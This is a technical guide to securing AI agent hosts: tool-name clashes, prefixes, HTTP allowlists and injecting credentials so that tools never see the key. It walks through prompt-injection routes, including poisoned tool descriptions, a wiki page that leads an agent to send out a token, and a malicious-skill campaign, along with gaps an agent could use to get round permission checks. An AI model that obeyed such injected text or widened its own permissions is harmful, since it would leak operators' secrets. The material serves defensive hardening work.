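When IronClaw 0.22.0 refuses a name, it logs a warning, but the registration function returns nothing. The function that loads WASM tools therefore carries on with the rest of the set-up, including the tool's credential settings, and reports success. The built-in tool keeps its name in the registry, but the part of the host that requested the registration receives a success report for a tool that was not registered.

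Codineer, another agent program written in Rust, treats a name clash as an error. The function in *registry.rs* that loads plugin tools compares each tool's name with the names of all built-in tools and of the plugin tools already checked. If it finds a match, it returns a message that includes the name and loads none of the plugin tools. A plugin tool can't take a built-in tool's name even when the built-in tool is hidden from the model.

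An error is better than a warning here, because a person or an agent can respond to it by choosing another name. But in Codineer, one badly named tool keeps every other plugin tool from loading, which could tempt an operator to remove the check. Rejecting only that tool and reporting why would be enough.

Nexo, a plugin framework also written in Rust, protects the identifiers of whole plugins rather than the names of tools. It has a fixed list of eight identifiers, including `browser`, `email` and `memory`, and the host can add a second list when it starts. Unlike IronClaw, Nexo refuses a plugin if its identifier is in either list. It does this even if the built-in component isn't loaded, and returns an error with the reason. A test fails if anyone changes the fixed list without updating the test, so a developer can't shorten the list by accident.

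### When a plugin may replace a built-in tool

People can have good reasons to replace a built-in tool. For instance, a company may want all web requests to go through its own filter, and the simplest way to do that is to give its own tool the built-in tool's name. If a host never allows this, people may edit its source code instead.

Hermes Agent groups tools into named bundles called *toolsets*. According to Nous Research's documentation, the registry rejects a new tool and logs an error if a tool from another toolset already has the same name. The new tool's code can request an exception by setting `override=True`. For a plugin to replace a built-in tool, the operator must also have set `allow_tool_override` for that plugin in the configuration file.

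Requiring both steps makes sense because a plugin's author knows whether it is meant to replace a built-in tool, but only the operator can decide whether that is acceptable on their machine. The decision also stays in a file where an auditor can find it. However, the setting is a single yes or no for each plugin, so an operator who lets a plugin replace the web search tool seems to let it replace the terminal too. The protection also fails if the agent can edit the configuration file.

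Hermes's rule depends on which tool registers first. The core tools normally get their names because they load first. A built-in tool that lacks its API key also keeps its name, because Hermes registers it and only hides it from the model's tool list. But if an optional tool fails to load, for example because a Python package is missing, Hermes logs the error and continues without registering it, so another tool can presumably take its name. This gap is similar to IronClaw's but narrower.

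Four Hermes tools have stronger protection: `todo_list`, `memory`, `session_search` and `delegate_task`. The program handles calls to them before it consults the registry, so another tool registered under one of their names would never receive the call. The model still gets their descriptions from the registry, so the ordinary rule matters for them too.

OpenClaw avoids some name clashes by reducing the number of tools that plugins need to register. Its core has one shared `message` tool. According to OpenClaw's documentation, plugins for particular messaging services work behind that tool and don't need to register their own sending tools.

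| Program | What the registry refuses | Name of a built-in tool that is not loaded | How it reports a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronClaw 0.22.0 | a listed name that the host also registered at startup | available | warning in the log |
| Hermes Agent | a name that another toolset holds, unless an override applies | probably available if the tool never registered | error in the log |
| Codineer | any built-in name and any duplicate among plugins | protected | error to the caller, and no plugin tools load |
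| Nexo (plugin identifiers) | any identifier on the fixed list or the host's own list | protected | error to the caller |

### Giving each source its own prefix

A list protects only the names that somebody put on it. A host can instead give each source of tools a *namespace*, usually a prefix, so tools from different sources can share a short name without clashing.

In PivotLLM's *toolspec* (2026), a shared format for tool packages, a package supplies a bare name such as `read`. The host adds a namespace such as `file` and publishes the tool as `file_read`. The host should choose the prefix because a package that set its own could use one that belongs to another tool. For the same reason, a host shouldn't rely on the trust level a skill declares for itself.

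Using an underscore as the separator can also make names ambiguous, since `file_read_all` could mean the tool `read_all` from `file` or the tool `all` from `file_read`. Synaps, a program for running agents in a terminal, avoids this by using a colon instead and forbidding colons in the names it joins.

Kiro CLI, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, stores the names of built-in tools and MCP tools as different types of data. A built-in tool has a plain name, while an MCP tool has a server name and a tool name. This keeps the host from accidentally treating an MCP tool named `shell` as the built-in `shell`. The model still sends its requests as text, so the host has to convert each one to the right type.

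The payments company Block compared both designs for its Trailblaze project. According to Block's *Trailmap scoped tool naming* (2026), putting the prefix into the name requires little change to the running program and keeps recordings of earlier calls unambiguous. However, people who write tools have to work with longer names and may run into a 64-character limit. Storing the prefix in a separate field keeps the names short, but every table, lookup and clash check then has to include that field. If a programmer forgets it in one place, the code there compares only the short names.

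Prefixes and protected lists also work well together. The Model Context Protocol combines them for *extensions*, which are additions to the protocol rather than tools. According to *ExtensionIdentifier implements Stringable*, a page of its documentation for PHP programmers, every extension needs a prefix that identifies its vendor, because a name without a prefix has no owner. The labels `mcp` and `modelcontextprotocol` are reserved for official extensions, so the protocol can protect two labels instead of a long list of names.

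A host could treat tools in the same way, giving built-in tools bare names and all other tools a prefix. It would refuse any outside tool without a prefix, so nobody would have to add each new built-in tool to a list. Wildcards would also become more useful, because a rule such as "ask before `github:*`" would cover everything from one source. The main drawback is that existing skills and saved instructions may refer to outside tools without the prefix, and someone would have to update them.

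### Capital letters, aliases and lookalikes

IronClaw 0.22.0 and Codineer's clash check both compare tool names exactly, so they treat `http` and `HTTP` as different names. This causes no problems as long as the rest of the host does the same.

When Codineer reads the list of tools that a user has allowed, it ignores capitalization, treats hyphens as underscores and accepts short forms such as `read` for `read_file`. These conveniences are reasonable, but two names that count as different when a tool registers can count as the same when Codineer applies permissions. A permission could then go to the wrong tool.

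The remedy is to convert every spelling of a tool's name into one standard form and use that form everywhere. In Codog, another coding agent, a single function converts a name or alias from the model into the name that Codog uses for both permission and execution checks, according to its documentation, *Package tools*. A host should register tools with the same function it uses for these checks.

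Aliases can also widen a rule without anyone noticing. In Microsoft's rules, `bash`, `shell` and `execute_bash` each match all the tools that run text commands, including those that control Azure and Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines). An administrator who allows `bash` may think they are allowing only one tool.

Lookalike names are mainly a danger to people who read approval prompts and logs. A host can rule out many of them by restricting the characters in a name. Nexo accepts only lower-case English letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, with a letter first and at most 64 characters. This excludes capital letters and letters from other alphabets that look like English ones, but it still allows both `agent-creator` and `agent_creator`. To treat these as the same name, a host has to ignore the difference between hyphens and underscores when it checks for clashes.

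No character rule catches an ordinary misspelling of a built-in name. The host can count the letter changes needed to turn a new name into each protected one, and flag the new name if any count is low. Legitimate names will sometimes be close too, so showing the operator both names is better than blocking the new one.

These problems also occur without an attacker. Nexo once had two validators, only one of which allowed hyphens, so the permissions that a plugin declared in one file never matched its identifier in another. IronClaw had a similar fault. NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v0.25.0* lists a fix that standardised names with underscores because WASM tools were failing to install.

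### Clashes between two outside servers

Protecting built-in names doesn't prevent name conflicts between two outside tools. A GitHub server and a Notion server could each reasonably offer a tool called `search`. If the host adds no prefix, the registry has to choose between them.

When two tools have the same name, the registry in IronClaw 0.22.0 keeps the one that registers last, unless the name is protected. Hermes keeps the earlier tool if the two belong to different toolsets. In both cases, which tool is kept may depend on the order the servers connect in, so a restart could change what `search` does. The model might then send a question about a private document to the wrong company.

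*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for agents that run on Kubernetes. All calls go through a *gateway*, a program between the agent and its tool servers that blocks the registration of tools whose names are identical or easy to confuse across servers. The paper presents a design without measurements, so it doesn't show how often the rule would block harmless tools. This could happen often with common names such as `search`. Prefixes would resolve most of these cases without blocking any tools, provided that the operator assigns each server's prefix instead of relying on the name the server supplies.

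Names can clash even within one product. NEAR AI's *ironclaw v0.12.0* fixes a conflict over the names `telegram` and `slack`, which appeared in both IronClaw's tool registry and its separate registry of messaging channels. An auditor should find out how many name registries a host has and whether anything checks for conflicts between them.

### Misleading descriptions

A tool with a unique, correctly prefixed name can still mislead the model through its description. The description might claim that the tool is the official way to send all payments, or contain instructions unrelated to the tool. Podala Narasimha treats descriptions as a place where prompt injection can occur and notes that researchers have demonstrated such attacks on widely used MCP clients.

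An honest description can be just as misleading if it is too broad. If the agent described `fetch_invoice` as a tool "for working with invoices", it might use the tool in a later conversation for a job it wasn't built to do.

Before the host registers the tool, somebody therefore has to read the description that the model will receive. In Hermes, a tool can have one description in its *schema*, the definition that the host sends to the model, and another in the registry's records. Nous Research warns that the model receives only the one in the schema, so a reviewer who reads the registry's version may be approving text that never reaches the model.

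The host can also supply a tool's description. In IronClaw 0.22.0, the function that registers WASM tools accepts a description that overrides the tool's own. An operator could use this to replace a marketplace tool's promotional description with one plain sentence.

Outside servers can change their tools' descriptions after approval. Podala Narasimha's gateway stores a hash of each tool's description and parameters at approval and quarantines the server if either changes. Like the content hash of a skill, this hash detects changes but doesn't flag a misleading sentence that the reviewer missed. It also doesn't cover the server's code, which can change while the description stays the same.

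### Registering fetch_invoice

Suppose the office manager's host uses the check from IronClaw 0.22.0 and has started with its usual built-in tools. The agent submits its tool as `fetch_invoice`. The name isn't on the protected list or in the startup set, so the host registers the tool.

Suppose the agent had named the tool `http`. This could easily be an honest mistake, since the tool does little more than send one web request, and the agent had been using the built-in `http` to read documentation while writing the code.

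| Name the agent chose | On the protected list? | In the startup set? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_invoice` | no | no | the host registers the tool |
| `http` | yes | yes | the host refuses, and the built-in `http` stays |

The refusal appears in the log as "Rejected tool registration: would shadow a built-in tool", together with the tool's name. Without the refusal, all the agent's calls to `http` would have gone to a tool that accepts only invoice numbers, and any standing permission for `http` would have applied to that tool, which uses the billing key.

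But the loading function still reports success, so the agent may think its tool is ready. When it calls `http` with an invoice number, the built-in tool rejects the call because it needs a web address. The agent could easily conclude that the billing provider is down or that its own code is faulty, and start rewriting a tool whose only problem is its name. If the host had returned an error that explained the clash, the agent could have renamed the tool and carried on.

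A host that adds prefixes to tool names would register the tool as something like `agent:fetch_invoice`, and even a tool named `agent:http` would not conflict with the built-in `http`. The office manager's rule allowing `fetch_*` would no longer match the invoice tool, because its full name starts with `agent:`. The rule about `*invoice*` would still match, so the host would ask before running the tool, as the office manager intended.

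## Limiting the domains and HTTP methods a tool can use

`fetch_invoice` is now registered under its own name, but its permission file still lets it send any kind of request to any address under `/v1/`, including those for refunds. The office manager only wants it to read invoices. Adding a few words to the permission file can limit it to that, if the host enforces them.

### The parts of a web request

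A program that wants something from an online service sends it a *request* over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers also use. To read invoice 1042, `fetch_invoice` sends a request to this address:

`https://api.billing.example/v1/invoices/1042`

The first part, `https`, is the *scheme*. With `https`, unlike plain `http`, the program encrypts the connection so that nobody along the way can read or alter the contents. The *domain*, `api.billing.example`, identifies the service. Permission files call the domain the "host", which is unrelated to the host program that runs the agent. The rest is the *path*, which identifies one thing within the service, here a single invoice.

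Each request also has a *method*, which isn't part of the address:

- `GET` fetches a copy of whatever is at the address.
- `POST` sends new data, for example to create an invoice.
- `PUT` and `PATCH` change what is there.
- `DELETE` removes it.

A tool can use the same address to read an invoice or delete it, depending on the HTTP method. Limiting addresses alone therefore can't allow reading while blocking deletion, and neither can the provider's all-purpose billing key.

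### What a tool gets without a permission file

A WASM tool in IronClaw starts with no access, and its permission file adds what it may use. If the tool has no permission file, or the file has no section on web requests, the host rejects every web request with the error "HTTP capability not granted". The host also rejects every request if the section exists but its list of allowed addresses is empty. Other programs may treat an empty list as no restriction, so an auditor should test what each program does with one.

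This default works because a sandboxed tool can send web requests only through the host. IronClaw runs its tools in Wasmtime, a program that executes WebAssembly, and checks each request before sending it.

Wasmtime's command-line program can't enforce a list of permitted domains. One of its developers, pchickey, told a user who asked for this that it probably wouldn't be possible in the near future either, according to the Bytecode Alliance's *Stream* (2025), an archive of discussions among Wasmtime's developers. Anyone who wants the check has to build Wasmtime into their own program and add it there, as NEAR AI did. An operator should therefore ask whether a product that runs its tools in WebAssembly also limits their domains.

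### The format of the file

The source code of IronClaw 0.24.0 contains a sample permission file for its Slack connection, which sets permissions for web requests and secrets in the same format that tools use. The section on web requests has a list called `allowlist`, whose sample entry has a `host` and a `path_prefix`, the text that a permitted path must begin with.

The file that the agent wrote for `fetch_invoice` doesn't match the sample. It follows the template in IronClaw's builder, which calls the list `allowed_endpoints` instead of `allowlist`. The file also lists its secrets under `allowed` instead of `allowed_names`. A host that looks for `allowlist` and doesn't find it would probably give the tool an empty list. The tool would then fail on its first request, which is annoying but safe.

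The name of the setting for methods is less certain. IronClaw's validator can limit methods, and *wasm sandbox*, an unofficial guide to IronClaw, calls the setting `methods` in a sample file. But the same sample gives the credentials as a plain list, while the source code uses named entries, so the guide isn't reliable on every detail. A wrong name would matter more here than for the list of addresses, because if the host ignored the setting, the entry would have no limit on methods. In IronClaw's own tests, such entries accept both `GET` and `POST`. The operator should send one forbidden request to check that the host enforces the limit.

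With the guide's name for the setting, the corrected section on web requests looks like this:

```json
{
    "http": {
        "allowlist": [
            {
                "host": "api.billing.example",
                "path_prefix": "/v1/invoices",
                "methods": ["GET"]
            }
        ]
    }
}
```

The agent wrote the first version of this file itself, so the limits are worth something only if the agent can't widen them later.

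### Why the file lists what is permitted

An operator could instead list the domains that a tool must not contact. Such a *denylist* never interrupts useful work, and it suits a tool that reads arbitrary web pages, since nobody can list their domains in advance.

For a tool like `fetch_invoice`, an *allowlist*, which names only what is permitted, is much safer than a denylist. Anyone can register a new domain in minutes, and a denylist can't include a domain that didn't exist when somebody wrote it. The allowlist above also excludes anything the billing provider adds later, such as a `/v1/payouts` address for changing bank details.

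Omissions from an allowlist are also easier to notice than omissions from a denylist. If an operator leaves a necessary domain off an allowlist, the tool stops working and somebody complains, but if a harmful domain is missing from a denylist, the tool appears to work normally.

An allowlist needs maintenance. When the provider moves its invoices from `/v1/` to `/v2/`, `fetch_invoice` will break until someone edits the file. This upkeep seems worthwhile for a tool that contacts one service, but it becomes a burden when an agent has fifty tools that all change often.

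### IronClaw's validator, step by step

The part of IronClaw 0.24.0 that compares a request with the allowlist is called the *validator*. For each request it receives the address and the method and works through these steps:

1. If the allowlist is empty, it refuses the request.
2. It splits the address into scheme, domain and path. It refuses anything that isn't a valid web address, and any address that contains a user name or password.
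3. It normalises the path, which means converting it to one standard spelling.
4. If the scheme isn't `https`, it refuses the request.
5. It compares the domain, path and method with each entry in the allowlist, and allows the request as soon as one entry matches all three.
6. If no entry matches, it refuses the request and works out a reason.

A web address can include a user name and an @ sign before the domain. Few services still need this old way of logging in. A person or a badly written program can mistake the user name for the domain, so the validator refuses all such addresses, even if the real domain is on the list.

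The validator normalises paths before comparing them because the same path can be written in many ways. A path can contain shorthand for "go up one level" and characters written as numeric codes. The validator resolves the shorthand and decodes the characters, so it checks where the path leads. It rejects invalid codes, and also codes that stand for a slash, because the next program to handle the request might interpret those differently. It also converts the domain to lower case, so the domain's capitalisation doesn't matter.

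IronClaw's validator has an option to accept plain HTTP, but the function that checks a tool's requests doesn't use it. So neither the agent nor a careless operator can turn off encryption for a tool by editing its allowlist.

A request has to match every field of a single entry. Suppose `fetch_invoice` later needs to record that someone has copied an invoice, and the provider accepts such records by `POST` under `/v1/copies`. The operator should add a second entry with that path and method, because adding `POST` to the existing entry would also let the tool create invoices.

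The check comes before the host attaches any credential, so a request that the validator refuses never carries the billing key.

### Six requests from fetch_invoice

The table shows what the validator does with six requests under the corrected file.

| Method | Address | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GET` | `https://api.billing.example/v1/invoices/1042` | allow | domain, path and method all match the entry |
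| `DELETE` | `https://api.billing.example/v1/invoices/1042` | refuse | the entry permits only `GET` |
| `GET` | `https://api.billing.example/v1/customers/88` | refuse | the path doesn't begin with `/v1/invoices` |
| `GET` | `http://api.billing.example/v1/invoices/1042` | refuse | the scheme is plain HTTP |
| `GET` | `https://clerk@api.billing.example/v1/invoices/1042` | refuse | the address contains a user name |
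| `GET` | `https://files.example/v1/invoices/1042` | refuse | the domain isn't on the list |

The agent's original file, with its key names corrected, would have allowed both the `DELETE` request and the request for a customer's record.

The new file also prevents the agent from marking invoices as paid on most services, where doing so takes a `POST`, `PUT` or `PATCH` request. The validator refuses these requests whether the agent was trying to help or following instructions in a supplier's note.

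IronClaw returns the reason for a refusal to the tool as an error, which is better than the warning it logs when it refuses a tool name. The agent can see that the method was the problem and tell the office manager. It can also see which line of the permission file blocked the request, so the host must deny the agent access to that file.

A request with several faults is rejected with only one reason. For instance, a plain HTTP request to the wrong domain fails on its scheme, and a developer would learn about the domain only after correcting the scheme. These six requests are also a good test for IronClaw 1.x, which may handle any of them differently after the rebuild.

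### Ports, path prefixes and redirects

A *port* is a number that selects one of several programs on the same computer. HTTPS uses port 443 unless the address specifies another. The validator in IronClaw 0.24.0 ignores the port when it compares a request with the allowlist, and one of its tests confirms that an entry for a computer's own address also covers port 8080 on that computer. This hardly matters for a large billing provider, but a small firm that runs several services on one machine, perhaps including an administration page on its own port, can't use an entry for that machine's address to permit only one service.

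Other formats are stricter. agentguard, a Python library for limiting agents, requires the scheme, domain and port to match exactly. Its code includes a warning that comparing whole addresses as plain text can let a different domain through. *HttpAllow*, a permission format documented for Rust programmers, has an optional list of ports in addition to the domain, scheme and methods.

A path prefix can cover more than it seems to. When IronClaw works out why it refused a request, it checks whether the path starts with the prefix, character by character. If the matching step does the same, the prefix `/v1/invoices` also covers `/v1/invoices-archive` and `/v1/invoices_export`. The office manager should therefore change the prefix to `/v1/invoices/`, which excludes both. This also excludes `/v1/invoices` itself, which on many services returns a list of every invoice, but `fetch_invoice` doesn't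 need that list.

The validator doesn't check the *query* either, which is the part of an address after the question mark. Services often use the query for harmless things such as sorting, but some use it to select an action. For those services, the path alone isn't enough to determine whether a request reads or writes data.

A *redirect* is a reply that sends the program to another address. A service may redirect for good reasons, such as a move to a new domain, but a host that checks only the first address could follow a redirect to an address that isn't on the list. The validator checks one address at a time, so the code that sends the request has to call it again for each new address or not follow redirects at all.

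According to the source code of version 0.24.0, IronClaw's built-in `http` tool follows at most three redirects, only for a plain `GET` without extra headers or data, and repeats its safety checks at each one. It treats a redirect as an error for every other request. Zagens, another agent program written in Rust, also checks every address in a chain of redirects, because a public address could otherwise redirect the program to a private one inside the operator's network.

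WASM tools send their requests through a different part of IronClaw, which may not check redirects as carefully. An operator can test this in a few minutes by permitting one domain that they control, redirecting it to a second domain that isn't on the list, and checking whether the second domain receives a request.

### Wildcards

An asterisk in an allowlist can stand for part of a domain, which saves work when a service uses many names, such as one for each region. Programs differ in what the asterisk covers. In IronClaw's tests, `*.example.com` covers both `api.example.com` and `sub.api.example.com`. In Zeph, another Rust program for agents, it covers only the first, because the asterisk stands for a single level. Zeph's rule also excludes `example.com` itself. If an operator copied a permission with an asterisk from Zeph to IronClaw, it would silently allow more domains.

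The larger problem is that one organisation may not control everything a wildcard covers. Many hosting and storage services give each customer a name under the provider's domain, so a wildcard for that domain includes every other customer, and any of them could be trying to steal data. Full domain names are safer, as they are in approval rules.

An omitted setting can also act as a wildcard. In Coder's *rules engine*, part of a firewall for coding agents, a rule can specify a domain, a path and a method, and it matches any value for the ones it omits. A rule that specifies only a domain therefore permits `DELETE` requests to every path on that domain. Coder refuses requests that match no rule, but this doesn't stop requests that an overly broad rule allows. It helps to check each entry in a permission file for missing settings.

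### What an allowlist can't prevent

Data can leave through a permitted domain. If a tool is allowed to write to a service that many people use, someone else with an account there may be able to collect what it sends. The corrected file makes this harder for `fetch_invoice` by limiting it to `GET` requests for invoices, but the validator still doesn't check what else a request contains.

The allowlist also limits only the tool it applies to. Once the model has read an invoice, it can call any other tool. IronClaw's built-in `http` tool has no domain allowlist. It requires HTTPS and blocks addresses inside the operator's own network, but a plain `GET` to any public website needs no approval unless the request involves a credential. If a supplier's note contained an injected instruction to send the firm's invoices elsewhere, the limits on `fetch_invoice` wouldn't stop the agent from sending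 them with `http`. For an agent that handles private data, the operator needs to restrict or remove `http` as well.

An IronClaw permission file can let a WASM tool call other tools, up to 20 times in one run, as well as make web requests. A tool with one permitted domain might therefore reach others by calling a tool that has many permitted domains, so a reviewer should read this permission together with the permissions of the tools it names.

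How well method limits work depends on how closely the service follows HTTP conventions. Under the HTTP standard, a `GET` request should only read data, but a service can ignore this. A badly designed billing service might cancel an invoice when it receives a `GET` request for a certain address under that invoice, and the corrected file would permit the request. Other services use `POST` even for searches, so an operator who permits only `GET` would block harmless reads. The operator has to check the provider's documentation to learn what each method does on the permitted path.

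Even a correct allowlist doesn't limit how many permitted requests a tool makes. `fetch_invoice` is allowed to read every invoice, and a bug could make it do so over and over. IronClaw caps a single run of a tool at 50 web requests. The permission file can also limit the request rate, and the sample file for Slack in IronClaw's source code allows 50 requests a minute and 1,000 an hour. A small firm with thirty invoices a month could set a much lower limit without affecting normal use.

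The biggest gap is code whose requests don't pass through the validator. An MCP server opens its own connections, as does a script that the agent runs through the shell, so controlling them requires a check outside the host.

### Checks in the host and on the network

A *firewall* blocks or permits network connections for a whole machine or container. A *proxy* is a program that relays other programs' requests and can refuse them. Either can enforce a list of permitted domains regardless of how the tool is written, as long as the tool has no other route to the internet.

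The two approaches have nearly opposite strengths:

| | Check inside the host | Proxy or firewall |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | requests that tools make through the host | all traffic from the machine, container or process behind it |
| Separate rules for each tool | yes | usually not, because the tools share one connection |
| Method and path of an HTTPS request | visible | visible only to a proxy that decrypts the traffic |
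| Shell commands and MCP servers | not covered | covered if they run behind it |
| What the agent learns from a refusal | which rule the request broke | often only that the connection failed |

HTTPS hides a request's path and method from everything between the client and the server, so an ordinary firewall can allow or block `api.billing.example` but can't limit a tool to reading from it. A proxy can check both if the operator installs a certificate that lets it decrypt the traffic. The proxy can then also read every password and key that passes through it, so the operator has to guard it carefully.

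Some proxies for agents work at this level of detail. clawpatrol can apply rules to the method, path, headers and contents of a web request. Unlike a list of web addresses, it can also distinguish kinds of database command, so an operator could let an agent read a table but not delete rows. On Linux and macOS, clawpatrol can send a single agent's traffic through the gateway without affecting the rest of the machine. This includes traffic from every program the agent starts, such as scripts it improvises in a shell.

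OpenClaw's *network proxy* describes a looser arrangement, in which the operator supplies the proxy and OpenClaw sends its traffic through it. The proxy's rules are the security boundary, and OpenClaw warns that it can't verify whether they block the right things. It advises operators to let only OpenClaw use the proxy, and to have the proxy look up each domain itself and check the resulting IP address. This check catches a harmless-looking domain that points to a machine inside the operator's network. IronClaw's validator compares only domain names, so it can't catch this.

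A program can ignore a proxy setting and connect directly, so the operator has to block every other route with a firewall or a container. The operator can test the block by trying a forbidden address from the agent's shell, where a developer is most likely to have overlooked something.

clawbox combines some of the advantages by sending the requests of both WASM tools and containers through one proxy, which checks the domains and logs every request. An operator then has one set of rules to maintain and one log to read. On the other hand, a fault in that proxy affects everything at once, whereas two separate checks would both have to fail.

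The host's check is enough on its own if every tool runs in the sandbox and the agent has no shell, no MCP servers and no unrestricted `http` tool, but few useful agents are so limited. A network check is enough on its own if all the tools need the same access and the operator can accept the worst that could happen at the permitted domains. An agent that reads public weather data and holds no keys might meet both conditions.

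An agent that can run arbitrary code and holds a valuable credential, like the office manager's agent, needs both the host's check and the firewall. The firewall has to allow every domain the system uses, including those of the model provider, the billing provider, and any other service the agent's tools contact. A shell command could therefore still reach `api.billing.example` with any method, unless the proxy decrypts the traffic. The host's check limits `fetch_invoice` to a much smaller part of what the firewall allows, and the firewall stops the shell from sending invoices to a domain that isn't on its list.

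Building a tool requires different network access from running it. To write `fetch_invoice`, the agent had to download documentation and third-party Rust code from several sites that the finished tool doesn't need. If builds run in a separate container, the operator can allow those sites there and leave them off the allowlist for daily use. With a single allowlist for both, every site the agent needed for a build stays open after the build is finished.

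## Giving a tool the use of a credential without the secret

The corrected permission file lets `fetch_invoice` request invoices, but the billing provider will reject any request without the billing key. The office manager has to let the tool use the key, but the easiest ways to do this would also let the tool copy it.

### Why environment variables expose every key

A *credential* is a secret, such as a password, an API key or an access token, that a service accepts as proof that a request comes from someone with permission. Many services don't check who is presenting an API key, so anyone who copies the key can use it from any computer until the provider cancels it.

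Developers often give a program its keys in *environment variables*, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This keeps keys out of source code that people may share. But all the code in a process can read all of its environment variables, and any program the process starts normally gets a copy. A plugin running inside the host's process can therefore read the keys to the email account and the bank, even if it needs neither.

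The agent's shell usually inherits the environment variables too. ZenML, which makes software for running AI systems, describes an agent that reads a wiki page containing an injected instruction to send a token from the agent's environment to an outside address. The agent obeys, using the same shell it uses for real work, and nothing crashes or raises an alarm.

The ClawHavoc campaign targeted a plaintext file of keys. Auth0, a company that sells login services, points out that encrypting the file or replacing the keys regularly would not have solved the main problem, because a malicious skill would still have had the same access as every other skill.

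The gate therefore has to settle three questions for each tool:

- Which secrets may it use?
- With which domains may it use them?
- Does it ever see the value?

With environment variables, the answers are all of them, any domain the process can reach, and yes.

### How IronClaw adds a key to a request

IronClaw encrypts each secret before storing it in its database, and a WASM tool has no function for reading one. Instead, the host adds the secret to the tool's outgoing request, a technique called *credential injection*.

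The permission file needs two entries for this. One lists the secrets the tool may use. The other is a *credential mapping*, which specifies the domains that may receive a secret and where it goes in the request. The secret usually goes in a *header*, a labelled line sent with the request. It can also go in the query part of the address, but an unofficial guide to IronClaw advises against this because addresses often end up in logs.

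For `fetch_invoice`, the entries would look roughly like this, alongside the allowlist:

```json
{
    "http": {
        "credentials": {
            "billing": {
                "secret_name": "billing_key",
                "location": "authorization_bearer",
                "host_patterns": ["api.billing.example"]
            }
        }
    },
    "secrets": {
        "allowed_names": ["billing_key"]
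    }
}
```

When the tool requests invoice 1042, the documentation for IronClaw gives this order of events:

1. The tool asks the host to send a `GET` request to the invoice's address. The request contains no key.
2. The host compares the request with the allowlist.
3. The host scans the request for anything that looks like a secret.
4. The host finds the mapping for `api.billing.example` and checks that `billing_key` is on the tool's list. If it isn't, the host refuses with the error "AccessDenied".
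5. The host decrypts the key in memory and adds it to the request.
6. The host sends the request.
7. The host scans the response for secrets and then passes it to the tool.

The first scan runs before the host adds the key, so it covers only what the tool wrote. A tool that can't read secrets shouldn't be sending any, so any match is suspicious.

In IronClaw 0.24.0, by contrast, the built-in `http` tool adds the key before scanning the whole request, so the scan includes the key. If the key has a format that the scanner blocks, `http` may refuse a legitimate request.

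### What the leak scan recognises

The scanner recognizes well-known keys by their typical formats. According to the unofficial guide, IronClaw blocks a request or response that contains a key from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub or Stripe. It replaces other access tokens with "[REDACTED]" if they follow the word "Bearer". It only logs a warning for a string of 64 hexadecimal characters, probably because harmless data such as content hashes often looks the same.

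A small billing provider may use a key format that matches none of these patterns. The office manager can test this by making up a fake key in the same format, having a harmless tool return it, and checking whether the host reacts. A pattern scan can also miss a secret in a known format if someone has altered it. The main protection is that the tool never has the key, and the scan is a useful backup.

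The response needs to be scanned because, as OpenClaw's documentation warns, a permitted service can send a credential back to the agent. A badly written service might do this by accident, for example in an error message that quotes the whole request.

### Asking whether a secret exists

IronClaw gives WASM tools one function concerning secrets, `secret-exists`. It takes a name and returns true or false.

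A tool only needs to check whether a credential is stored, not read its value. If nobody has stored a billing key, `fetch_invoice` can tell the user so, instead of sending a request without a key and passing on a confusing rejection. The tool doesn't need the value because the host adds it to the request. If the tool could read the value, a programming mistake could put it into the tool's output, and from there into the conversation and the logs.

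Even if a tool gets only yes-or-no answers, it could work out which banks and services the operator uses by trying many names. IronClaw's interface definition therefore limits the function to names that the tool has permission to check. These names can include wildcards, but full names are safer here too, because a tool whose list contains `openai_*` may also ask about, and use, any secret that the operator later stores under a name beginning with `openai_`.

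In IronClaw 0.24.0, the function behind `secret-exists` checks only whether the name is on the tool's list of permitted secrets. Unless other code adds a second check, the tool gets "true" for a permitted secret that nobody has stored. A tool should therefore also handle a rejection from the provider for lack of a key.

### What one tool's declaration does for another

When IronClaw 0.22.0 registers a WASM tool, it copies the tool's credential mappings into a *credential registry* shared by the whole host. The built-in `http` tool reads this registry. In version 0.24.0, IronClaw looks up the domain of each `http` request and adds every secret mapped to that domain. The `http` code doesn't check which secrets, paths and methods are allowed for the WASM tool that supplied the mapping.

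Registering `fetch_invoice` therefore changes what `http` can do. Before, the billing provider would have rejected any `http` request from the agent because it carried no key. Now the host adds the key, and `http` supports `GET`, `POST`, `PUT`, `PATCH` and `DELETE`, so the agent can use it to cancel an invoice, even though `fetch_invoice` can't.

Once somebody has set up a GitHub tool, this design lets the agent use the rest of GitHub's service through `http` without a separate tool for each function and without exposing the key to the model. A request with a key in a header can't follow a redirect, so a redirect can't carry the key to another domain.

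The host asks for approval before `http` contacts any domain that has a mapped credential, even for a `GET`, unless the user has auto-approved `http`. An office manager who auto-approved it to stop prompts during ordinary research would also have removed the last check on cancelling invoices.

Whoever writes a mapping also chooses its domains, and so can influence where `http` sends a secret. When the agent builds a tool, it also writes the mapping. A reviewer should treat every mapping as a permission for `http` as well as for the tool that declares it.

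Version 0.22.0 still adds a tool's mappings to the credential registry after refusing the tool's name, so a mapping can take effect without its tool. If the agent had named its invoice tool `http`, the built-in `http` would have been able to use the billing key.

A mapping may also remain after its tool is removed. According to the unofficial guide, IronClaw removes a tool's mappings when it unregisters the tool, but the removal function in IronClaw 0.22.0 removes only the tool itself. Other code may remove the mappings. An operator who hasn't auto-approved `http` can test this by removing a tool and asking the agent to fetch a page from the tool's domain with a plain `GET`. If the host asks for approval, a credential is still mapped to that domain.

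A safer registry would record which tool declared each mapping and apply that tool's limits to every request that uses the secret. Until a host does this, the operator can remove `http` or leave its approval prompt on.

### Code in containers

IronClaw can't keep every secret hidden from code that runs in a Docker container. Container traffic goes through a proxy, which can add a key to a plain HTTP request but not to an HTTPS request, because it can't decrypt it. IronClaw therefore lets a job in a container fetch decrypted credentials from the host, according to its network security reference.

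The host gives each job its own random token, which gives access only to the secrets granted to that job, and cancels the token when it cleans up the container. While the job is running, though, any code in the container that obtains the token can read those secrets, so an operator should give the job a key made only for that job.

### Keeping secrets on a separate gateway

IronClaw keeps secrets in the same system that runs the agent, so someone who took over the host could probably obtain them. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine where the agent has no login. The agent's machine holds only *placeholders*, names that stand for secrets.

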